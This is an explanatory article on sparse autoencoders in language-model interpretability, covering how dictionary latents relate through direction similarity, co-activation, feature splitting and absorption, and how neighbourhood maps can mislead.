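# How the latents of a sparse autoencoder are related: neighbourhoods, co-activation and composition

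## What a learned dictionary is and how its latents can be related

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is called the dictionary, and each entry is a latent. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, to find out what a model represents as it reads a text. They usually study latents one at a time, looking at the passages on which a latent is active and giving it a label such as "legal language" or "the word Monday". But latents are also related to each other. Some point in nearly the same direction, some are active on the same words, some jointly represent a single quantity, and some seem to be combinations of others.

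### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation vector, x. Its coordinates are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. SAEs rest on a hypothesis about why this happens. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) states it as four assumptions: the network computes many features of its input, each feature has its own direction, the network represents several features at once by adding their directions, and only a small share of all features is active at any moment. If these assumptions hold, a method that looks for ways to write x as a sum of a few directions should find the features.

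The SAE does this in two steps. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the encoder turns x into a list of activations, one per latent:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then rebuilds x from that list:

x ≈ x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b_dec

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i, which is never negative and is zero for most latents on most tokens. The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and σ sets small or negative values to zero. The decoder directions have length one. Otherwise, one could double dᵢ and halve fᵢ without changing the sum, so the size of an activation would be arbitrary.

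A latent has two parts with separate weights. The encoder determines when the latent fires, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The two usually match, but they don't have to.

Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity term, penalizes active latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lieberum and colleagues define S as the number of latents with non-zero activation, while the earliest SAEs used the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty). TopK SAEs drop the sparsity term and keep only the k largest activations on each input. BatchTopK, as *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it, applies the limit across a batch, so that k latents are active per input on average.

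A dictionary's width is the number of latents it contains, and its L0 is the average number active on one token. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, has widths from about 16,400 to about a million, and more than 30 million latents across its main release. One of its SAEs, which Li and colleagues studied, has roughly 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41, so about 0.25 per cent of the dictionary is active on a typical token. Early SAEs were much smaller. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into what the company counted as more than 4,000 features.

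A dictionary with more directions than x has dimensions can express the same x with many different codes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) concludes that choosing one of them requires a further principle. In an SAE that principle is sparsity, a preference of whoever wrote the loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating an SAE as if it revealed the one true set of features.

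### Latents and features

It therefore helps to distinguish a latent, which is a component of the SAE, from a feature, which is a property that the model itself represents. A latent may or may not match a feature. Older papers use "feature" for both, and Lieberum and colleagues adopted "latent" to end the confusion. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*

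Unlike a latent, a feature has no exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three candidates: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The first is too broad, since "cat plus car" would count as a feature. The second excludes anything people do not yet understand. They used the third, though they admitted that it was slightly circular. Nobody can therefore check a dictionary against a list of the model's real features, so most of the evidence about the structure of dictionaries is indirect.

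### Why related latents need an explanation

In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be at right angles to each other. If some overlap is acceptable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a model uses this extra room to represent more features than it has dimensions, with directions that overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like a faint activation of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. When features are rarely active, they rarely interfere with each other, so the overlap does little harm.

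Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on very small networks. They compressed a vector of artificial features into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and reconstructed it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and discarded the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

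Their analysis explains the tidy shapes. When features are sparse, inputs with a single active feature matter most to the loss. On these inputs, the loss from interference depends only on how much the active feature's direction overlaps with the others. If all features are also independent, equally frequent and equally important, minimising this loss amounts to a version of the Thomson problem of arranging mutually repelling points on a sphere, so the features end up as far apart as the space allows.

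On this account, two directions overlap only because there was no room to keep them apart, so which pairs overlap should be meaningless. Li and colleagues note that, in contrast to the toy model, the first maps of SAE latents showed neighbourhoods of related latents. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the positions of feature vectors hold information that superposition does not explain. Scherlis, commenting on the essay, pointed out that the cosine similarities between directions are full of meaning, which they should not be if directions overlap only for lack of space.

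The toy model's prediction holds for independent features, so this does not refute it. Elhage and colleagues also found other arrangements when features were correlated, and they thought it very unclear how much of their geometry would carry over to real networks. The toy model provides a baseline, and clusters of related latents are a departure from it that needs explaining.

### Four relations between two latents

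Latents can be related in several ways, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone trains an SAE on a model that processes text from shop websites. Seven latents each fire on the name of a different day of the week, and their decoder directions are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order. An eighth latent, "opening hours", fires on every token in a list of opening times except the word "Sunday", and its direction is at right angles to the plane of the circle. A ninth latent fires only on "Sunday" in such a list, where the ordinary "Sunday" latent doesn't fire either. Its direction is halfway between those of the "Sunday" and "opening hours" latents.

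The first relation is similarity of direction. It is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" are 51 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.62.

The second relation, co-activation, means that two latents are active together. For example, the "Monday" and "opening hours" latents both fire on the word "Monday" in a list of opening times. Whether two latents co-activate can depend on the window of text considered. The "Monday" and "Tuesday" latents never fire on the same token, but they often fire in the same list.

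In the third relation, several latents jointly encode one variable. The day of the week is a position on the circle, and Tuesday's place between Monday and Wednesday is encoded in the arrangement of all seven directions, not in any single latent. Real models have such arrangements. The Apollo Research essay rightly emphasizes that the days lie on their circle in order, which is a stronger finding than similarity between them.

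Composition is the fourth. The ninth latent packs into one direction what "Sunday" and "opening hours" encode separately.

| Pair | Cosine | Active on the same token? | Parts of one variable? | One combines the other with something else? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" and "Tuesday" | 0.62 | never | yes | no |
| "Monday" and "Thursday" | −0.90 | never | yes | no |
| "Monday" and "opening hours" | 0 | often | no | no |
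| "Sunday in opening hours" and "Sunday" | 0.71 | never | no | yes |

Every pair in the table is related in at least one way and unrelated in at least one other. "Monday" and "Thursday" belong to the same variable but point in almost opposite directions. A search for similar directions would find the first and last pairs but could not distinguish between them, although one reflects a cycle and the other a combination.

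Suvorikova and colleagues prove more generally that neither similarity of direction nor co-activation constrains the other, even in an SAE that reconstructs its input perfectly. In their first construction, activations lie along a single direction g, with varying strength z. One latent fires when z is at most 2, and another fires when z is larger. Both have the direction g, so their cosine is 1, but they never fire together. In the second construction, two perpendicular directions always occur together at equal strength. Each direction has its own latent, so the two latents have a cosine of 0 but always fire together.

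They also warn that two nearly parallel latents can push the model's output in opposite ways. Such latents share a large component and differ in a small one, so if the later layers ignore the large component, only the small difference affects the output. Strictly, this holds for a linear approximation to the later layers.

### The model's organisation or the training's

Three effects of SAE training have names, and all three change how latents relate.

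- Feature splitting replaces one latent in a narrow dictionary with several more specific ones in a wider dictionary; in an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), "punctuation marks" breaks up into commas, periods and question marks.
- Feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named, is a specific latent taking over a general latent's role, so that the general one stays silent where it should fire.
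- Feature hedging, a term from Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, is a too-narrow dictionary mixing parts of correlated features into one latent.

A recurring question is whether latents cluster, fire together or combine because of how the model is organised or because of what the SAE's training rewards.

The invented dictionary contains an example of each. Suppose the model represents the word "Sunday" in a list of opening times with two separate features, one for the day and one for the list, each at strength 1. The SAE can rebuild this equally well with two active latents or with the ninth latent alone at strength √2. Using the ninth latent reduces the number of active latents from 2 to 1, and an L1 penalty from 2 to about 1.41. If there is a latent to spare, the loss therefore favours the combination, whether or not the model itself represents Sunday opening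 hours as a concept. The circle of days is harder to explain in this way. The sparsity term doesn't depend on whether Tuesday's direction lies between Monday's and Wednesday's, so the order more plausibly comes from the model and the text it learned from.

Someone who reads latents one at a time can misjudge both what a silent latent implies and what an active one contributes. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe an example in Gemma 2 2B. One latent appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S tokens it catches; 1 is perfect). It does not fire on the token "short". The model can still spell the word, so it would be wrong to conclude from the latent's silence that the model does not represent the first letter. A second latent, active on forms of "short", has a small component along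 the "starts with S" direction. It is about a fifth as aligned with that direction as the first latent but fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching this second latent off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect when the researchers first removed its "starts with S" component.

This matters little for first letters, but Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues point out that it matters far more for someone who relies on a latent to flag bias or deceptive behaviour, because the cases where the latent fails to fire look just like cases where the behaviour is absent. The opposite mistake is to dismiss all relations between latents as by-products of training. In the shop example, a reader who did this would see seven separate detectors for seven words, and no sign that the model represents the order of the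 days.

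## What the angle between two decoder directions shows

Similarity of direction is the cheapest of the four relations to measure. The decoder directions are columns of a weight matrix, so anyone who has downloaded an SAE can compare all its latents without running the language model on any text. Because the directions have length one, the cosine similarity of latents i and j is simply their inner product:

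cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) = ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩

The number is hard to read on its own. It needs a baseline, meaning the cosine that unrelated directions would have.

### The chance level

Two random unit vectors in n dimensions have a cosine of zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the vector that each layer takes as input and adds to, has 2,304 dimensions. The standard deviation is therefore 1/48, or about 0.02, so random directions are almost perpendicular.

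A nearest neighbour is the closest of many candidates, so its cosine should be judged against a higher threshold. Among 16,384 random directions in this space, the one nearest to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.083 with it, and the closest of all 134 million pairs has a cosine of about 0.12. A cosine of 0.08 would be remarkable for two latents chosen in advance, but a nearest neighbour would typically have one that high by chance.

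The average over all pairs is much less informative. Suvorikova and colleagues cite a classical result that, for m unit vectors in n dimensions, the mean squared cosine between distinct vectors is at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)), which is close to 1/n when m is much larger than n. A dictionary of 16,128 latents made up of seven copies each of 2,304 perpendicular directions reaches this lower limit exactly, although every latent has six duplicates. The average can therefore completely hide redundancy that shows up in the largest cosines.

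All these figures assume that every direction is equally likely, but real activations are spread unevenly. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that transformer activations cluster around a dominant mean direction. If every decoder direction had a cosine of 0.3 with such a direction and was otherwise random, the average pair would have a cosine of 0.3², or 0.09. That is higher than a nearest neighbour reaches by chance when directions are spread evenly.

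An SAE can absorb a constant mean into its offset b_dec, so its latents' decoder directions need not lean toward that mean. The baseline also rises if activations vary more in some directions than in others. If they varied in only 100 of the 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions within those 100 would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the nearest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of almost 0.4. A fair baseline therefore uses random directions drawn with the same mean and covariance as the model's activations. Compared with that baseline, a neighbour with a cosine of 0.3 may be ordinary.

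### What a high cosine can mean

A cosine well above the baseline shows that two directions share a component. At least four situations produce one:

- The latents are duplicates, with the same direction and the same pattern of firing.
- They are fragments of one concept. Each adds the same direction to the reconstruction, but on different inputs, as happens in feature splitting.
- One is general and the other specific. If a specific latent has absorbed the general one's direction at relative strength c, their cosine is c/√(1 + c²). This is 0.71 when both parts are equally strong and only 0.2 when c is 0.2.
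- They share a context. Latents for two different words in computer code may both include a component for "this is code". If each has a cosine of 0.6 with that component and the rest is unrelated, their cosine is 0.36.

The cosine alone does not separate these cases. Zhang and Wang examined where latents with similar decoder directions fire in a large sample of SAEs. In 21.5 per cent of the pairs, the two latents fired at largely separate positions in the text, as fragments would. In another 15.3 per cent, one latent fired largely at positions where the other also fired. Most pairs fitted neither description.

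Zhang and Wang call the fragment pattern "feature sharding" and test one case in detail, from an SAE with about 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model. One latent fires on "the", and another fires on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74. The latents fired 316 and 57 times in the sample but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts, at positions where neither latent was active. The additions raised the score of "aim" as the next token by an average of 0.56 and 0.61, and the changes they caused had a cosine of 0.94.

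The two directions affected the later layers even more similarly than their angle suggests. This result comes from one pair tested on one target word. Whether the pair is one concept split in two also depends on how finely one divides concepts, since "the" and "whose" have related but different grammatical functions.

### Opposite directions

A cosine near −1 is as unlikely to arise by chance as a cosine near 1. It often occurs because the two latents represent opposite sides of the same axis. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so one latent can represent only one side. If the model uses both sides, the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions.

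Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs among dense latents, which they define as latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. To find them systematically, they gave each latent i a score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(wᵢ, wⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the latent's encoder vector. If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Near-duplicates would also score highly, but none were observed among the dense latents. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. The link between density and opposition held for two SAE types and in both GPT-2 and Gemma models.

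They also tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents, which did not happen when they removed the subspace spanned by an equally large set of other latents. The dense signal therefore comes from the model's activations. But the SAE uses two latents for one axis because its latent activations must be non-negative.

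Opposite directions do not imply opposite meanings either. In one text, one latent of an opposed pair in layer 12 appeared to follow "casino facts" and the other "looking for a buyer". In another text, the same two latents followed healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and had a language model judge which one the resulting text resembled. The judgement was unclear in 4 per cent of cases when the judge was given example passages from the same text, and in 71 per cent when the examples came from other texts. The axis may track whichever topic is currently active, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out a general property that is hard to put into words.

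Opposite directions can also belong to two unrelated features that a model places on one axis to save dimensions, like the opposed pairs in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues.

### Decoder or encoder

Zhang and Wang give two reasons to look for redundancy by comparing the latents' decoder directions rather than their encoder vectors.

Activations cluster around a mean direction, so a latent whose encoder vector pointed near that mean would fire on almost everything. Training for sparsity therefore pushes encoder vectors to nearly 90 degrees from the mean. Zhang and Wang conclude that encoder vectors cannot reliably align with concepts, but this doesn't follow, because a vector that avoids one direction can still align with a concept in all the others.

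Their argument from merging is better. If two latents have the same encoder vector and offset, they always fire together with equal strength, so a single latent can replace both with a lower sparsity penalty, as in the example of Sunday opening hours. The loss therefore already penalises redundancy in the encoder, but it does not directly penalise two latents that have the same decoder direction and fire on different inputs.

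The two constructions by Suvorikova and colleagues described earlier fit this argument. Merging the perpendicular latents that always fire together would lower the sparsity penalty, whereas merging the parallel latents that take turns firing would leave it unchanged. Real dictionaries should therefore contain more latents that share a direction without firing together than latents that always fire together but have different directions.

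Zhang and Wang compared more than 600 SAEs, counting two latents as redundant when their decoder cosine was at least 0.7. They ranked latents by dominance, a latent's average share of total activation. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. The redundant pairs in that quarter had an average encoder cosine of 0.43, against 0.66 in the rest of the dictionary. The latents that contribute most to the reconstruction are thus especially likely to have similar decoder directions but fire under different conditions.

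Calling these pairs "redundant" overstates their similarity. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, and only half of the squared length of one lies along the other. As a check, Zhang and Wang compared written explanations of the latents and found that they became more alike as the decoder cosine rose, with a rank correlation of 0.42. The cosine is therefore informative about shared meaning but leaves much of it unexplained.

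### Direction, firing and effect on the output

Suvorikova and colleagues place the decoder cosine alongside two other measures. Activation similarity compares patterns of firing:

ρ(i, j) = E[fᵢ fⱼ] / √(E[fᵢ²] E[fⱼ²])

E is the average over inputs. The result is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.

Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when someone removes each latent's contribution. If F is the map from the activation vector x to the output, removing latent i changes the output by

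eᵢ(x) = F(x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ) − F(x)

Causal similarity is the cosine between these changes, taken over all inputs together. The three measures are therefore cosines between directions, between activations across inputs, and between changes in output.

A simplification shows how they are connected. Suppose the later layers act on small changes like a fixed matrix J. Removing latent i then changes the output by −fᵢ(x) J dᵢ. The inner product of two such changes, averaged over inputs, is E[fᵢ fⱼ] · ⟨J dᵢ, J dⱼ⟩, and dividing by their sizes gives

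causal similarity = ρ(i, j) · cos(J dᵢ, J dⱼ)

This formula depends on the angle between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them, not on the decoder cosine. Two perpendicular directions can therefore have the same effect if J maps them to the same vector, and two nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects. Since no cosine exceeds 1, causal similarity can never be larger than activation similarity.

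Zhang and Wang measured 0.94 for the latents for "the" and "whose", which is roughly the angle term, cos(J dᵢ, J dⱼ). But these latents hardly ever fire together. If all their activations had the same size, ρ and their causal similarity would both be about 0.05. The two directions are therefore nearly interchangeable for steering the model, even though the latents are almost unrelated when the aim is to find which one was responsible for a particular output.

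Real models are not linear, so J changes with the input. Suvorikova and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, and this bound grows with the curvature of F and the size of the activations. They do not measure causal similarity on a trained SAE.

Their experiments compare SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. The simplest experiment uses TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. They trained five SAEs, each with 64 latents, on the 64-dimensional output of one layer, using the same data in the same order. They then looked for each latent's counterpart in the other four SAEs.

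| Agreement between two SAEs (average over ten pairs) | By decoder cosine | By activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity in the best one-to-one pairing | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Mean similarity to the nearest counterpart | 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.63 |
| Share of latents with a counterpart at 0.7 or above | 1% | 29 to 31% |

The dictionaries share almost no latents by decoder direction at the 0.7 threshold, but nearly a third by activation similarity. However, the two measures have different baselines. In 64 dimensions, the nearest of 64 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.29 with it. Activation similarity is never negative, and in these SAEs each token activates 16 of the 64 latents. So two unrelated latents that each fire on a quarter of tokens at constant strength would have an activation similarity of 0.25. When Suvorikova and colleagues subtracted the mean activations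 first, agreement in the one-to-one pairing fell from 0.57 to about 0.48. Even so, the dictionaries agree more than chance would produce on both measures, though they don't fully match on either.

One-to-one pairing is also too strict when one dictionary uses several latents for what another represents with one. The main method Suvorikova and colleagues propose is therefore optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Each latent gets a weight proportional to its mean squared activation, and the penalty for moving a unit of weight from latent i to latent j is 2(1 − ρ(i, j)). A latent can divide its weight among several counterparts. In one example, two latents from different SAEs both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99 per cent of the first latent's weight goes to the second, but this makes up only 55 per cent of the second latent's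 weight. The rest comes from other latents in the first dictionary, because the second latent also covers some of what they represent.

Unlike decoder cosines, this measure depends on the text the model reads. The five small SAEs agreed slightly less on stories about families than on stories about animals, with average costs of 1.054 and 1.028. The 95 per cent interval for the difference was 0.023 to 0.030. The effect did not carry over to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M or a larger TinyStories model: with ten SAEs for each, all three intervals included zero. More consistently, weakly active latents caused a disproportionate share of the disagreement. In the larger models, the latents that held the last 10 per cent of the activation energy accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the cost.

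### A close match that never fires

Researchers also use the cosine to decide whether an SAE has found a known feature. They find the latent whose direction is closest to the feature's and count the feature as recovered if the cosine between the two is high enough. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested whether a latent matched this way also behaves as expected from its direction.

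Bal used a small network similar to that of Elhage and colleagues, so that the true features were known. The network compressed 32 artificial features, each absent 95 per cent of the time, into 8 dimensions, keeping 22 and dropping the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed vectors and audited two TopK SAEs, a good one with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13. Bal matched each kept feature to the latent with the largest absolute cosine and counted the feature as recovered if that value was at least 0.90.

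For each matched feature and latent, Bal presented inputs that contained only that feature and set the latent's activation to zero. The "ablation specificity" is the drop in the feature's reconstructed value divided by the average change in the other features. The median was 169 in the good SAE and exactly zero in the poor one. Across both SAEs, the cosine correlated with the logarithm of the specificity (r = 0.657). Closer matches tended to have more specific effects, but the cosine accounted for less than half of the variation in that logarithm.

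The exceptions are matches in which the latent never fires when its feature is present, so switching the latent off changes nothing. This happened in 17 of the 22 matches in the poor SAE and in 2 of the 22 in the good one. Those 2 matches both had cosines above 0.9999. The abstract lists the 17 as having passed the recovery bar, but the detailed results identify only one of them, at 0.92, as above it.

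The 0.90 threshold is also low for a space of only 8 dimensions. The nearest of 128 random directions to a feature typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.83 with it, and a random dictionary would "recover" about 11 per cent of features. SAEs with k = 13 averaged the same 11 per cent in Bal's first comparison.

Bal later repeated the audit with fixed numerical settings, which led to different trained weights. The poor SAE now recovered 18 features, but the matching latent never fired for 3 of them. The good SAE again recovered all 22, and the matching latent never fired for 2. Among matches whose latents fired, the correlation was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one. The cosine was therefore less reliable in the poor SAE, where checking was most needed. However, 21 and 18 matches are few, and the poor SAE's recovery had changed greatly between runs.

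The two silent matches in the good SAE have a geometric cause. The network stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for their common axis. That latent fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. Its cosine with feature 8 was −0.9997, which counted as a near-perfect match because Bal, following common practice, ignored the sign. Keeping the sign would have revealed both silent matches, but it would not reveal every failure. On a different build of the same software, another latent with a cosine of 0.92 stayed silent because TopK selected other latents.

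Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, with 83 hand-written concepts. Only 7 concepts met the threshold, which is too few to estimate a rate, and the matching latent never fired for 1 of them. A handful of latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, and this recurred in three separately written batches. Bal takes this as a sign that the dictionary had not split these directions finely enough. The cause could also be a component common to many of the model's activations, since a latent pointing along it would be fairly close to almost everything.

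## Maps of which latents lie near each other

Cosine similarity compares only two latents at a time, so researchers who want an overview draw a map, which is a scatter plot with one point per latent. Latents with similar decoder directions should lie close together on the map. These maps gave an early view of feature splitting and of clusters of related latents, but it is easy to read too much into them.

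### How a map is made

The usual method is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). It starts from the distance δᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) between decoder directions. For each latent i, it finds the k nearest other latents, often with k = 15, and links i to each of them with a weight:

w(i→j) = exp(−(δᵢⱼ − ρᵢ)/σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. UMAP sets σᵢ so that the weights add up to log₂ k, which is about 3.9 for k = 15. It then merges the links from i to j and from j to i into one. Two latents get no link if neither is on the other's list of nearest neighbours.

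UMAP then lays out all the points in a plane and moves them in small steps. Linked points attract each other in proportion to the weight of their link, and randomly chosen pairs repel each other. t-SNE, an older method, uses different formulas but also adjusts its scale to each point's surroundings and mainly preserves neighbours.

Finally, someone labels the points, usually with a short description that a language model wrote after seeing passages on which the latent fires.

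### What each step loses

A map of decoder directions doesn't show when the latents fire. Even a latent that never fires has a decoder direction, so it appears on the map unless someone removes it.

The neighbour lists keep the order of the nearest latents but not their distances. Because the formula subtracts ρᵢ, the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, whether its cosine is 0.9 or no higher than chance would produce. A latent with no truly similar latents is therefore connected to its neighbours as strongly as a latent with many.

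The map also doesn't show when two latents point in opposite directions. In the invented shop dictionary, "Monday" and "Thursday" have a cosine of −0.90 and so a distance of 1.90, while two perpendicular latents have a distance of 1. UMAP would not link the two days, and the map would not distinguish them from an unrelated pair.

Reducing the map to two dimensions also distorts distances. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from each other, compared with 2,305 in a space of 2,304 dimensions. If eleven latents all have the same cosine with each other, any flat map must show some pairs as closer than others.

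This is why several things that catch the eye on a map cannot be read literally:

- **The size of a cluster.** UMAP rescales distances around each latent, so ten latents with cosines of 0.9 can take up as much room as ten with cosines of 0.3. The area depends more on the number of latents and on a setting for the minimum spacing.
- **A gap.** It shows that few links cross it. Its width depends on how strongly points repel each other and how long the layout runs.
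- **A long distance.** Unlinked points only repel each other, whatever their cosine. Where two distant clusters end up relative to each other depends largely on the starting positions.

Short distances can mislead as well. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B in which two latents for music albums are nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP plot distorts their proximity. A pair that looks close on a map is therefore worth checking against the cosine, which takes one line of code.

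### The 2023 map of a one-layer model

For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic trained SAEs of several widths on the same 512 neurons, so the directions of their latents can be shown on one map. The researchers plotted the latents of three SAEs, with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, in two dimensions and saw tight clusters for Arabic script, base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits) and many other specific contexts. They took this as confirmation that similar latents have small angles between their directions.

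They judged this by eye. For a second, interactive map of the two narrower dictionaries, they used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points. But they ran it on a ten-dimensional UMAP layout instead of the original directions, so some of the distortions described above also affect the groups. They also accepted groups as small as three latents, and with a minimum that low, the algorithm would probably find some groups among random directions too. They did not report a comparison with random directions laid out in the same way.

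The clusters nevertheless changed how Anthropic thought about superposition. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues had suggested that features spread out roughly evenly. Related features may clump because they fire together, but the researchers thought it was more important that they have similar effects on the model's output. For example, several latents might fire on full stops in different contexts, and all of them would predict a space followed by a capital letter. To produce similar predictions, they would have to change the neurons in similar ways, so their directions would be close. The toy model did not include such shared effects.

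### The neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer. Maps of this size are too large to take in at once, so they chose individual latents and examined the ones nearby, again measuring closeness by cosine similarity.

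Latents for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, were close to the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County were farther away, and those for tourist destinations elsewhere, including the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye, were farther still. Templeton and colleagues concluded that the distance between decoder directions roughly reflects how related the concepts are.

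They described two other neighbourhoods in detail. Near a latent for immunology, one cluster concerned weakened immune systems. Farther from that cluster in one direction, the latents concerned specific diseases, then immune responses, then organs. In another direction, they concerned microscopic parts such as antibodies, then techniques such as vaccination. Latents for legal and social immunity formed a separate cluster at the edge. The neighbourhood of "inner conflict" had no clean clusters, but latents for balancing trade-offs were near latents for opposing principles and legal conflict, and farther from latents for guilt and reluctance.

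Legal immunity appears near medical immunity because of the cosines, so its presence there is informative, but the distance between the two on the map is less so. A member of the team picked out the regions of interest by looking at the maps, and nobody checked whether a reader who didn't know the labels would draw the same boundaries. The best support for the general conclusion comes from Zhang and Wang's work on other models, which compares decoder cosines with written explanations and doesn't use a layout.

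The labels are also less precise than they look. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent fires mostly on inputs unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues themselves report that its weaker activations include similar bridges and other landmarks. A map labelled by the strongest activations can therefore make neighbouring latents look more distinct than they are.

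### How one latent becomes several

Plotting latents from autoencoders of several widths on one map shows feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one "San Francisco" latent in the smallest autoencoder corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

The base64 latents in the one-layer model are the best-documented case. The dictionary with 512 latents has a single one, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. With 4,096 latents there are three, which together cover roughly the same tokens:

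- One fires mainly on letters.
- One fires mainly on digits. It predicts nearly the same next tokens as the letter latent but gives digits a much lower score. The tokenizer explains this: it merges adjacent digits into one token, so a token made of digits is not followed by another.
- One fires on strings that contain readable text when decoded. The researchers first suspected this because it responded strongly to a token that stands for six spaces.

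With 16,384 latents there are many more. At least the difference between letters and digits helps the model predict the next token, so the three-way split is not arbitrary. The three decoder directions are similar, but Anthropic found that the encoder vectors are further apart in direction, which helps the SAE distinguish the three cases. Zhang and Wang later found the same pattern among dominant latents.

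Splitting does not always produce a simple tree. Anthropic traced latents for mathematical and scientific prose through the three widths, linking them by the masked cosine similarity of their activations. This measure compares two latents on the tokens where the first fires, then on the tokens where the second fires, and takes the larger value. If a general latent fires on 100 tokens and a specific one fires on 4 of these, all at equal strength, their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.2 but their masked similarity is 1.

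The researchers linked latents above a threshold of about 0.4, chosen to keep the graph readable. In the resulting graph, some latents split and others merged from one dictionary width to the next. The narrowest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which predicted words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The widest had one for "the" in machine learning, which predicted "dataset" and "classifier".

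Masked similarity can be high between unrelated latents when a dictionary contains dense latents. A latent that fires at constant strength on a random 16 per cent of tokens would have a masked similarity of about 0.4 with every rarer latent, whether or not the two are related. Most latents in the 2023 dictionaries were far too sparse for this to matter.

A map of directions can also fail to show a split. The narrow dictionary had a latent for the token "P" at the start of a word, and wider ones had many latents for "P" in particular contexts. The researchers found these by manually inspecting latents, not by looking for similar directions.

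### Why frequent concepts get the extra latents

The training loss is an average over tokens, so a new latent that lowers the loss by g on a share p of tokens lowers the average by p · g. For example, refining an existing concept that appears on one token in 1,000, with a gain of 0.1 each time, would lower the average by 0.0001. Representing a new concept that appears on one token in 100,000, with a gain of 1 each time, would lower it by 0.00001, a tenth as much, even though the gain per token is larger.

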